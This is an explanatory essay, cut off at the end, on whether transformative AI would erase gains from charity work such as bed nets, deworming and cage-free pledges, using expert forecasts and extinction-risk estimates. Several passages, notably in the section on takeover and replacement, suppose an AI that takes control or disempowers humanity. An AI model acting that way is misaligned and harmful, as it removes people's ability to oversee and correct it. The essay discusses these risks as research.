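# Would transformative AI erase the gains made before it? The reset model and its premises

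## The claim and where it comes from

The reset claim is that improvements people make to the world now will make little or no difference after transformative AI arrives. It comes up mostly among donors, charity workers and researchers in and around effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by how much good a dollar or a working year does in each. Someone who treats children for worms in the hope that they will earn more as adults, for example, expects the benefit to build up over decades. Proponents of the reset claim argue that if AI remakes the world in the meantime, most of that benefit will either never arrive or stop mattering.

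People reach this conclusion through three arguments. In the extinction argument, AI kills everyone, so nobody is left to enjoy the earlier gains. In the benevolent argument, a superintelligence with good aims ends malaria, poverty and factory farming however bad they are when it arrives, so earlier progress makes no difference to where the world ends up. In the growth argument, the economy expands so fast that a gain worth a lot today looks tiny beside what people have afterwards. The three arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

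A gain made before transformative AI is the difference between how things go with some piece of work and how they would have gone without it. If a company would have dropped caged eggs in 2035 anyway, a campaign that gets it to do so in 2028 has gained seven years. The reset claim is about how much of that difference remains once AI has changed everything around it.

### The terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on AI's effect on the world, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the scale with three examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress.

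Many writers speak instead of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can sensibly plan for both, even though they couldn't say which step took them into the cloud. Ord thinks we are already entering the cloud. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but grants that this is debatable.

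Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals that somebody meant it to have, so it matters whose goals they are. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) describe an authoritarian leader who builds a superintelligence to match the leader's own aims and then hands society over to it. That system would be aligned with the leader. The benevolent version of the reset claim therefore needs more than alignment in this sense. The goals of the AI, or of the people directing it, must also include fixing the problem in question.

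The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and remakes the world. It might be short, if a system that improves itself becomes superintelligent within months. The Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, leans towards a longer transition in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* and suggests thinking of it as many separate changes spread across time and place. A longer transition leaves more years in which ordinary good work can produce benefits.

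### Four kinds of gain

The claim bears unevenly on different kinds of work, mainly because they pay out on different schedules.

A charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets can save children who would have died of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost at around $4,000 per life saved, and Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, still ranks nets among the most cost-effective ways known to save a child. A net wears out after about three years, as a commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay pointed out, so the spending has its effect quickly, but a two-year-old saved in 2026 would only turn thirty in 2054.

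The benefits of deworming take longer to arrive. Pills that clear intestinal worms are cheap, and much of the case for handing them out rests on contested evidence that treated children earn more as adults. *Economic losers*, by the charity analysts at SoGive, notes that the large effects on earnings and consumption in the best-known experiment, in Busia, Kenya, are not statistically significant, and that nobody knows the mechanism. *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024) tries to reconcile the conflicting studies. If the pills do raise earnings, the reset claim is about a pay rise that begins ten or fifteen years from now and is supposed to last a working life.

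A food company's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs works differently again. It spares hens from living in cages, and the gain recurs with each new flock for as long as the company keeps the pledge and people farm hens.

The last case is a change in public moral attitudes, such as a growing conviction that animal suffering matters. These changes are slow and hard to measure, but they might influence what people ask AI to do. If so, a good part of their value would come after the transition.

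### From washing out to AGI

The worry that good effects fade is older than the worry about AI. Philosophers discussed it in debates about longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. Greaves and MacAskill named this objection the "washing-out hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks over time, fast enough that near-term effects usually dominate.

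"Washing out" can mean either that an action's effects fade over time or that our ability to predict them fades while the effects continue. Greaves and MacAskill were concerned with expected value, judged on what people know when they decide. They thought the corresponding claim about actual effects was false, because small acts can have large, distant consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, modelled how our ability to predict effects fades. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argued that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now open to us will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

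Greaves and MacAskill accepted that the effects of some decisions wash out, and looked for exceptions. They found them in "persistent states", their term for conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of several such states, and people can now shift the odds between them, the effect of doing so will not wash out quickly. Their examples included human extinction and a civilisation controlled by a superintelligence, which could copy itself indefinitely and keep its goals.

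So AI entered this debate as a reason to think that some effects would last. According to the reset claim, the same event would stop other effects from lasting, because the world would settle into a new state that does not depend on, for example, whether a particular company kept its promise about eggs. The reset claim also brings the horizon much closer. Greaves and MacAskill suggested that the far future begins after a hundred years, and they used bed nets as their benchmark for good done before then. A transition in the 2030s would fall well within the lifetime of a child protected by a bed net.

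Tristan Cook gave an early written statement of the reset idea in July 2022. Cook divided the work of global health and animal welfare funders into fast interventions, such as pain relief, whose benefits are immediate but don't last, and slow ones, such as schooling or better animal welfare laws, which produce value for years. Cook then asked readers to suppose that AGI was one year away and that slow interventions would have no effects after it arrived. In a footnote, Cook explained that by then we might all be living in a post-scarcity world or all be dead. Cook made this simplifying assumption for a model of how funders should time their spending, and only weakly endorsed even the model's practical conclusions. The footnote still summarizes the whole argument, covering extinction and abundance but none of the outcomes in between.

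A few weeks later, freedomandutility (2022) asked in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* whether people in other fields were taking any of this into account. Cook's impression was that they mostly were not. Someone who worked on bed nets at the Against Malaria Foundation replied that AGI forecasts didn't affect the daily work, but that vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides did, and the foundation followed those closely. Another commenter thought charities were right to ignore AGI, because somebody has to plan for a future without it. A third said that an effective altruism movement founded in 1950 might have spent forty years on nuclear war at the expense of everything else.

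The clearest early statement of the growth version appeared in a 2023 forum discussion titled *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*. The opening post suggested that anyone who expects AI to go fairly well should also expect extremely rapid growth, and should therefore be much less excited about deworming and other programmes that raise incomes over several decades. It also suggested that nobody can predict with much confidence what an action taken today will do in a world so changed. Either objection could hold without the other. Growth could shrink the value of a dewormed worker's extra earnings even if everyone foresaw it perfectly, and an inability to predict the future doesn't mean those earnings will lose their value. People have continued to conflate the two objections. The first person to reply challenged a different premise by asking whether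 the growth would reach poor people in developing countries at all.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 people were making the argument with little hedging. In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) asked why anyone who expects an aligned superintelligence would spend time and money on issues it will probably solve. The Rethink Priorities team reported hearing similar things from potential funders and from people in other fields, who had begun to doubt their own projects.

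The team's essay is the fullest reply from that period. It covers the AI that solves everything and the AI that kills everyone. Instead of the growth version, it takes up the advice to wait, which holds that AI will upset so many plans that people should save resources until its effects are clearer. The team rejected all three as general rules and called for case-by-case judgements. Some commenters thought the essay argued against the wrong claim. One said that AI could matter more than other work without making that work useless, which is a claim about priorities and doesn't imply that earlier gains are lost. Another proposed a milder reset, in which AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of the expected value of other causes. The team agreed that AI could remove substantial parts of the value of many projects but rejected a standard discount, because AI might also make some problems worse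 or raise the stakes of decisions people make now.

The same distinction was already implicit in a comment on Cook's post. Jackson Wagner wrote that it would be close to parody for a funder who became convinced AGI was imminent to rush money into quick welfare gains, since such a funder would surely try to influence AGI instead. When the exchange came up again in February 2025, in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, Wagner explained that the remark was aimed at giant donors, and that ordinary people who give to effective global health charities are doing something admirable.

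The dispute has been sharpest among animal advocates, because so much of their work consists of slow changes to law, business and opinion. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Jamie Harris urged them to change their strategies. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) tentatively concluded, after about two days of work, that radical changes to the field were not yet warranted.

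In 2026 *The future will be weirder than that* took a much harder line, arguing that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the future radically strange. It saw no plausible middle course in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on. The essay was a response to advocates who expect AI to make cultivated meat (meat grown from cells, without slaughter) cheap, but farm lobbies to keep getting it banned. It argued that nobody has given a reason to think present-day politics would still apply after AGI. In the comments, the author added that traditional advocacy still makes sense as preparation in case AGI comes late.

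The argument has reached the large funders in global health. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that traditional programmes remain an important way to improve lives in poorer countries. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work on global health in an era of transformative AI, including groundwork for an institution that would make sure the benefits of AI reach the global poor. In July it announced a one-off increase in funding for conventional health charities in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* links that decision partly to a belief that AI could transform global health.

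### When transformative AI might arrive

How much this matters to a particular project depends on when transformative AI arrives, and informed people disagree about that by decades. The forecasts Ord collected in early 2026 differ partly because they don't all concern the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (early 2025) | AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 |
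| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 (80% interval) |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | Broad |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80% interval) |
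| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Broad |

The central dates don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, gives a 28 per cent chance that it comes during the current US presidential term and 35 per cent for the next, but 24 per cent for some time after the term following that. Ord concludes that the reasonable response to so much expert disagreement is to spread probability broadly rather than settle on "short" or "long" timelines.

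Nearly everyone, however, now expects AGI sooner than they once did. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about fifty years until AGI to about five. The policy researcher Helen Toner has observed that "long" timelines, which once meant no sign of AGI for thirty years, now often mean ten or twenty. Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, cites experts' shift towards earlier dates as one reason for speeding up its grants.

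An eight-year-old who takes a deworming pill in 2026 and starts work at eighteen would do so in 2036. If the transition begins on Kokotajlo's central date, it begins six years before the child starts work. The worker would get two years of higher earnings before Ord's central date and nine before Erdil's. A bed net hung in 2026 would wear out by about 2029, before every central date in the table except Amodei's.

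## What it means for a gain to be erased

A worker who gets higher pay from 2036 and meets the transition in 2038 has had two better years, and nothing that happens later can undo them. To work out how much of a gain is at risk, let D(t) be the difference in value, in year t, between the history with the work and the history without it, and let T be the year in which the transition begins. Then:

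total benefit = (sum of D(t) before T) + (sum of D(t) from T onwards)

The reset claim is only that D(t) is close to zero in every year from T onwards. AI arrives in both histories, so its benefits and harms cancel out of D(t) unless the work changes them. We therefore can't tell whether an earlier gain survives just from how much good AI does.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes the same comparison on a larger scale. He draws history as a curve whose height is the value of the world at each moment, so the value of changing history is the area between the old curve and the new one. This only works if value can be at least roughly added up and each bit of it belongs to a particular time. Some moral views don't fit, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad similarly splits the value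 of an option into a short-term and a long-term part and measures changes in each against a baseline, such as doing nothing. Here, the transition marks the line between the short term and the long term.

People who make the reset claim often forget the years before T. In the comments on Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), one commenter granted that if superintelligence either kills us all or quickly lifts everyone out of poverty, almost everything we do today is "pretty meaningless". That is false of anything that helps people before then. Albert, who had asked why anyone keeps working on problems AI will solve, agreed in the discussion that malaria donations would be worthwhile even if AGI were certain to arrive soon and end all disease. A donor in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* took the two extreme outcomes as a reason to give aggressively to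 global health now. That seems sensible for someone who wants to help the global poor and thinks the opportunity will soon end.

### How the later difference can shrink

If AI kills everyone, D(t) is zero after the transition because neither world contains anyone the work affects. Some animals might survive, or the AI itself might have experiences that matter, but a dewormed child's extra earnings would make no difference to them.

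In the benevolent version, both worlds are full of people and reach the same good state. Something similar has happened to cities after wars. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, reports that half a century after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam, researchers could no longer detect any effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption. Thorstad cites such findings as evidence that few actions have large effects that persist. The bombs still did great harm, and D(t) was enormous and negative during the war and the rebuilding. A city can return to its old path even though the people who were killed lost decades of life.

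Convergence also takes time. If the transition begins in 2035 and its benefits take ten years to reach a Kenyan village, work done there in 2026 can keep making a difference until 2045.

The growth version is different because the gain may still be there. Suppose a project adds one unit of value a year when the world produces 100, and still adds one when the world produces 100,000. Its share has fallen from 1 per cent to a thousandth of 1 per cent, but the people it helps benefit just as much as before. For a permanent improvement of fixed size, Ord's formula multiplies the size of the improvement by the number of years it lasts, and doesn't include the value of everything else in the world.

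A gain becomes worthless only when D(t) goes to zero. Its size relative to other gains matters when someone has to choose between them. Thorstad accepts one very lopsided comparison, at least for the sake of argument. The Space Guard Survey, a set of American projects that has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, cost $70 million. On a low estimate of how many people could live in the future, and with some generous assumptions about averting an impact, it saved lives at about $7 each in expectation. The best conventional charities need several thousand dollars per life. Thorstad says that an option "swamps" the others when its expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of anything else on offer. A funder who accepts the $7 figure has a strong reason to pay for telescopes before bed nets, but that doesn't make the lives bed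 nets save any less valuable.

The growth version also contains a better argument for expecting a smaller D(t). D(t) measures value, and money is only a means to it. An extra $200 a year does less for a rich worker than for a poor one, so if growth makes the dewormed worker rich, the extra pay will do less good. A larger world economy is a reason to expect a smaller D(t) only if some of the growth reaches the worker.

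### Obsolete methods and early arrivals

AI might make a method useless without undoing what it has already achieved. Suppose AI helps scientists wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes in 2035. Nobody would need a bed net in 2036, but the children whom nets saved in 2028 would still be alive. The unused nets would lose their value, as would the warehouses and expertise that a charity built up to distribute them. This should worry a donor who is paying for capacity that a charity will use mainly in the 2040s, but it matters little to one who is buying nets to hang next month.

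The two issues got mixed up in a discussion of the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Chris Leong asked whether the fund had allowed for AI changing the world so much that the impact of current charities becomes moot. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, replied that giving to animal charities doesn't commit them to today's methods, and that AI might make it vastly cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. Leong suspected that organisations adapt less easily than Davis implied. Both have a point about what charities will be able to do later, but that doesn't change the benefit to hens that have already lived outside cages.

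The natural end of a gain that was always temporary also looks like erasure. For the egg campaign that gained seven years, from 2028 to 2035, D(t) falls to zero in 2035 with or without AI. If the transition comes in 2040, nothing is left to erase. If it comes in 2032 and AI ends egg farming at once, the hens have still had four of the seven years. AI can only remove a difference that would otherwise have lasted, and for a lot of good work that difference is smaller than its supporters assume.

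Ord thinks this problem affects most supposedly permanent improvements. Someone who makes a scientific discovery usually just makes it sooner than somebody else would have. Even farming, which changed the course of history, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* distinguishes changing where we are going from changing "just how soon we get there".

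Arriving sooner can still be worth more than it first appears, because one early improvement may bring others forward behind it. Suppose a campaign puts public concern for animals a year ahead of schedule, and every later reform then comes a year early as well, until the transition puts both histories in the same place. Ord's approximation for a temporary shift like this is:

benefit ≈ (yearly value when the shift ends − yearly value now) × length of the shift

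If reforms would have raised the world's yearly value by 10 units by the transition at time T, staying a year ahead of that schedule throughout would add about 10 units of value in total. All of that benefit arrives before T, so an AI that later fixes everything doesn't erase it.

### The four gains

The gains from deworming could easily be erased, because the main one, higher earnings in adulthood, comes years after treatment. If AI kills everyone in 2034, an eight-year-old who took the pills in 2026 never earns a wage. If a benevolent AI instead ends poverty, treated and untreated workers end up equally well off.

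Cage-free pledges have a similar delay. As another commenter on Matthews's essay put it, a pledge is worth roughly nothing if humanity ends before the company can fulfil it. But once the company has changed its suppliers, each flock adds a benefit that later events can't undo. If an AI abolished cages everywhere, the pledge would stop adding benefits. Economic growth alone would not have this effect, because a cage is as bad for a hen in a rich world as in a poor one.

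Transformative AI might or might not erase a change in moral attitudes. If AI would arrive at the same values whatever the public thought, the change makes no difference after T. If values become fixed around the time of the transition, an earlier improvement could last as long as civilisation does. Ord calls a permanent proportional improvement an "enhancement", and its value grows with both the length of the future and the value of each year. Making every year 1 per cent better is worth a thousand times as much in a future that is a thousand times as valuable. An enormous future, which is supposed to dwarf earlier gains, would therefore make this one much larger.

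### The child who lives to see it

The reset claim fits a saved child worst, though AI could still cut that child's life short. D(t) counts the life year by year, so if a net saves a two-year-old in 2026 and AI kills everyone in 2038, the child has gained twelve years instead of sixty or more. People sometimes treat bed nets as safe from a reset because they work quickly. One commenter on Matthews's essay said that, for the nets' direct impact, the world only has to last as long as they do. Another correctly replied that the usual calculation of their benefits assumes that the children, mostly under five, live full lives and enjoy forty years of higher income.

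If the transition goes well, both worlds get rid of malaria and become rich and healthy, but the child is alive in only one of them. From then on, D(t) includes the whole value of the child's life in each year. If AI makes lives longer and better, D(t) goes up after the transition. So the benevolent version, which wipes out the gain from deworming, makes the gain from saving a child larger.

This point came up in an October 2022 exchange about GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities. GiveWell was discounting later benefits by 4 per cent a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that a catastrophe or major change would stop the benefits from arriving. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued that 1.4 points was far too low. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50 per cent,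 or about 3.8 per cent a year if the yearly chance stays constant. OscarD suggested a total discount rate of 7 per cent, which would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45 per cent. With the median date of 2059 from a survey of 738 experts, the total rate would be 5 per cent and the cut 19 per cent.

A commenter, MichaelStJules, objected to applying any such rate to everything. If people saved by charities live longer or better lives because of AI, saving them does more good than GiveWell thought. MichaelStJules would therefore discount life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe, but accepted that income gains would probably lose value. AI might also cure a child's illness before a donation had time to help, but MichaelStJules thought this unlikely because GiveWell mostly funds benefits that arrive within a couple of years. OscarD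 called these good points and added that the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today might be well over a hundred.

If that is right, a single AI discount is unsuitable, because the same good outcome counts against deworming and in favour of nets. The Rethink Priorities fund nevertheless uses one, cutting the estimated cost-effectiveness of all its options outside AI safety by 40 per cent. Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. The cut does not depend on when a benefit arrives. Davis hopes that a later version will distinguish between work that becomes less effective and work that stops having any effect, and will consider when each would happen.

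Nardo, in *Cleo Nardo's quick takes*, put the argument into numbers. A donor with $5,000 can save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or give a year's salary to each of five Kenyan families, about ten adults. In Nardo's model, an ordinary life lasts 80 years and contains one unit of welfare a year, and the cash adds another unit a year. If superintelligence comes, it arrives after 50 years and gives everyone still alive a lifespan of 1,000 years, with 1,000 units of welfare in each remaining year. Nardo made these figures up for illustration. The model scores each benefit by how much it raises the logarithm of a person's lifetime welfare, which in effect measures the benefit relative to the welfare in the rest of that life. The lower half of the table adds up the same welfare without taking logarithms.

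| Benefit | No superintelligence | Superintelligence after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved child, Nardo's measure | 2.77 | 12.15 |
| Cash for ten adults, Nardo's measure | 6.93 | 0.0005 |
| Saved child, simple total | 75 | 950,045 |
| Cash for ten adults, simple total | 800 | 500 |

On either measure, superintelligence reverses the order and puts the child far ahead. But the cash transfers become nearly worthless only on Nardo's measure. In the simple total they keep 500 of their 800 units, because the families had fifty better years before the AI came. With the logarithm, those years count for almost nothing next to the 950,000 units that follow. Someone could defend that as a view about what makes a life go well, but it is a further moral premise that doesn't follow from a forecast about AI.

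The child's side of the argument also has a moral premise. Nardo assumes a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how things go for particular people. Someone who cares only about total happiness might reply that a superintelligence could create as many happy people as there was room for, so one child more or fewer at the start would not change the total. But as in the example of the bombed city, restoring the population to its old size does not bring back the people who died. Most people think it is terrible for a child to die even if the parents later have another, and anyone who agrees should count the saved child's later life as a gain.

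Extinction has the opposite effect, though a small chance of a very long life can outweigh a large chance of an early death. A child with a 90 per cent chance of dying in ten years and a 10 per cent chance of living another thousand has an average of 109 years left. Almost all of that average comes from the thousand-year life, so anyone who distrusts small chances of large benefits will give the average less weight.

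The table below shows what happens to the four gains after the transition under each version, assuming its premises are true. For growth, the new wealth is also assumed to reach the people the work helped.

| Earlier gain | AI kills everyone | A benevolent AI fixes everything | Growth becomes explosive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child saved by a bed net | Ends | Grows, as the child's life gets longer and better | Grows, as the child becomes richer |
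| Higher pay after deworming | Ends, possibly before the first wage | Disappears once AI has ended poverty | Shrinks, because extra money does less for a rich worker |
| A cage-free pledge | Ends, and comes to nothing if the company has not yet acted | Disappears once AI has ended the use of cages | Remains while the pledge holds and people farm hens |
| Greater public concern for animals | Ends | Disappears if AI would reach the same values anyway; otherwise may last and grow | Remains, and may grow as people gain more power to act on it |

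## Extinction and how far to discount for it

To count against a particular project, the extinction argument needs four premises:

1. Transformative AI arrives before most of the project's benefits do.
2. It kills everyone.
3. Nothing of value that depended on the project outlasts humanity.
4. The project does not itself change the chance of extinction.

The first premise fits slow work such as deworming much better than work that pays off quickly. As for the third, wages don't outlast the people who earn them, and most farmed hens would not live long without anyone to feed them. Of the four gains, only attitudes could conceivably survive us. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up some concern for animals and keep it after humans died out. That is speculative, and an AI that kills eight billion people seems unlikely to have learned compassion from them.

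Even a minute effect on the risk of extinction would matter when judging ordinary charity. With more than eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives in expectation. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, that is as good as spending $32,000 on bed nets. People usually assume that ordinary charity has no effect on the risk, which seems fair for deworming, though nobody can measure an effect that small or tell whether a typical health programme raises or lowers the risk. A change in moral attitudes is more likely to affect it, because voters and engineers act on their attitudes when they decide how to build AI.

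### Takeover and replacement

Many warnings about AI concern something other than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quoted words don't mention extinction, although the headline does. An AI that took over might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no say in what happens next.

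If an AI took over but left humans alive, the four gains would fare differently. A child saved from malaria would still be living, in conditions that might be good or terrible. The extra pay from deworming would be worth nothing if human work no longer earned anything. Chickens might stay in cages, or farming might end because the AI used the land for something else. Since a takeover could lead to any of these outcomes, the calculation should count a takeover that spares humanity separately from extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the chance of a takeover without extinction is another 10 per cent, and half of a gain would survive such a takeover. The expected share of the gain that survives is then 0.8 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 85 per cent.

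Another civilisation might also follow ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. He also considers extinctions that leave no AI successor. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not develop intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If that never happened, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent.

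These figures are guesses based on very little evidence, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values. If each kind of replacement has a 50 per cent chance, there is only about a one in four chance that our corner of the universe stays empty. Someone who thinks the replacements would be as good as us should therefore value preventing extinction less, for its effect on the far future, than someone who assumes nothing would replace us. MacAskill uses 75 per cent less as an illustration. Preventing extinction would still be worth a great deal on this view, and the reduction doesn't apply to the value of the lives that people alive today would lose.

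Whether another intelligent species replaces humanity makes almost no difference to the value of an earlier gain. A species that evolves two hundred million years from now gets nothing from a Kenyan worker's pay rise in 2040. In the notation of the last section, D(t), the difference the work makes in year t, is zero after extinction either way. MacAskill's estimates are relevant to how much to spend on preventing extinction compared with other things, but they give no reason to think that the gains from deworming would survive extinction.

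### How likely extinction is

The best-known figures come from a survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

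The question includes the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expected AI to take over but leave everyone alive could answer 30 per cent while putting extinction at 1 per cent. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that person's estimate of extinction, and nobody can work out the estimate itself from the published numbers.

The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of three variants of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and the median for each was 5 or 10 per cent. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them and did not mention risk in the invitation, and 15 per cent took part. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a high response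 rate among people already worried about AI can't have produced that result.

That is a good reply to the charge of bias. But people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, so 5 per cent could just be what people write down when they consider something unlikely but don't want to rule it out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough, and defends them mainly as evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes another survey of researchers that the group ran in 2024.

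Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts who are surveyed regularly. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. Such an event could leave billions alive, so the estimates are again upper limits on the probability of extinction. They gave separate estimates for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The rapid case is the relevant one here because the argument assumes that transformative AI arrives.

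Some researchers at AI companies give much higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects his estimate and two higher ones, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

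| Who | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Over 10% |
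| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams (as reported in the press) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. Shendruk also restates Hubinger's claim as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which shortens the period from a decade to about four years. That slip would matter when discounting for extinction, because the date determines which benefits are at risk.

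Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. These answers are poor evidence of anything except what was in the models' training data. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations.

Shendruk is right about the data, and we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 4 per cent or 8. But judging earlier gains doesn't require that much precision.

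### From a risk to a discount

To allow for extinction, multiply the benefit in each year by the chance that humanity is still there to receive it. With S(t) for the chance of surviving to year t:

expected benefit = sum over all years of D(t) × S(t)

This is ordinary expected value. It doesn't assume that future people matter less or that later benefits are worth less if they arrive.

Suppose a project produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, and the transition comes at the end of year 5. If the transition has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the first 5 units arrive before it and the other 35 each have a 90 per cent chance of arriving. The expected benefit is 5 + (0.9 × 35), or 36.5 units out of 40. If the transition were certain to erase every later benefit, only the first 5 units would be left. Someone who concludes from "AI might kill us all" that long-term projects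 are pointless is in effect treating a 10 per cent chance of losing the later benefits as a certainty.

The table repeats the calculation for other risks. The last column is for a project whose 40 units all come after the transition. An example is giving a deworming pill to an eight-year-old today, if AI arrives before the child starts work.

| Chance that the transition kills everyone | Benefits start now | Benefits start after the transition |
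| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 38.3 | 38 |
| 10% | 36.5 | 36 |
| 16.2% | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 20 |
| 70% | 15.5 | 12 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 4 |
| Every later benefit is certain to disappear | 5 | 0 |

A given risk of extinction reduces a project's expected value by at most the same percentage. If a slow project looked 11 per cent better than a fast one before accounting for AI, a 10 per cent risk would make them equal. A 50 per cent risk would do so if the slow project had looked twice as good, and a 90 per cent risk if it had looked ten times as good. Estimates of what deworming achieves are uncertain by far more than 11 per cent, so under most of the forecasts above, extinction has little effect on the comparison, though it has a large effect for somebody who agrees with Irving or Williams.

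The survey's mean estimate of extinction risk is a better guide here than its median. Expected benefit falls linearly as the risk rises, so a person who gave every respondent's estimate equal weight should use the average. That person would expect 34.3 units instead of the 38.3 that the median implies. The mean risk is higher than the median because of the pessimists in the survey, whose estimates should count if there is a real chance that they are right.

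The same calculation applies to a child saved by a bed net, with years of life in place of years of pay. If the child would otherwise live sixty more years, a 10 per cent risk of extinction at the end of year 5 leaves 5 + (0.9 × 55), or 54.5 expected years. This figure doesn't include any gain from longer or better lives if things go well.

The 10 per cent discount is the chance that a particular worker will not be alive to collect a particular pay rise. One could object that it is far too small for the end of the world. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Phib raised a similar concern with Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Phib doubted that any discount rate could capture the loss from an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential). That is true, but the harm extinction would do to everybody else is a reason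 to try to prevent it, and doesn't lower the value of the pay rise any further.

### GiveWell's 4 per cent

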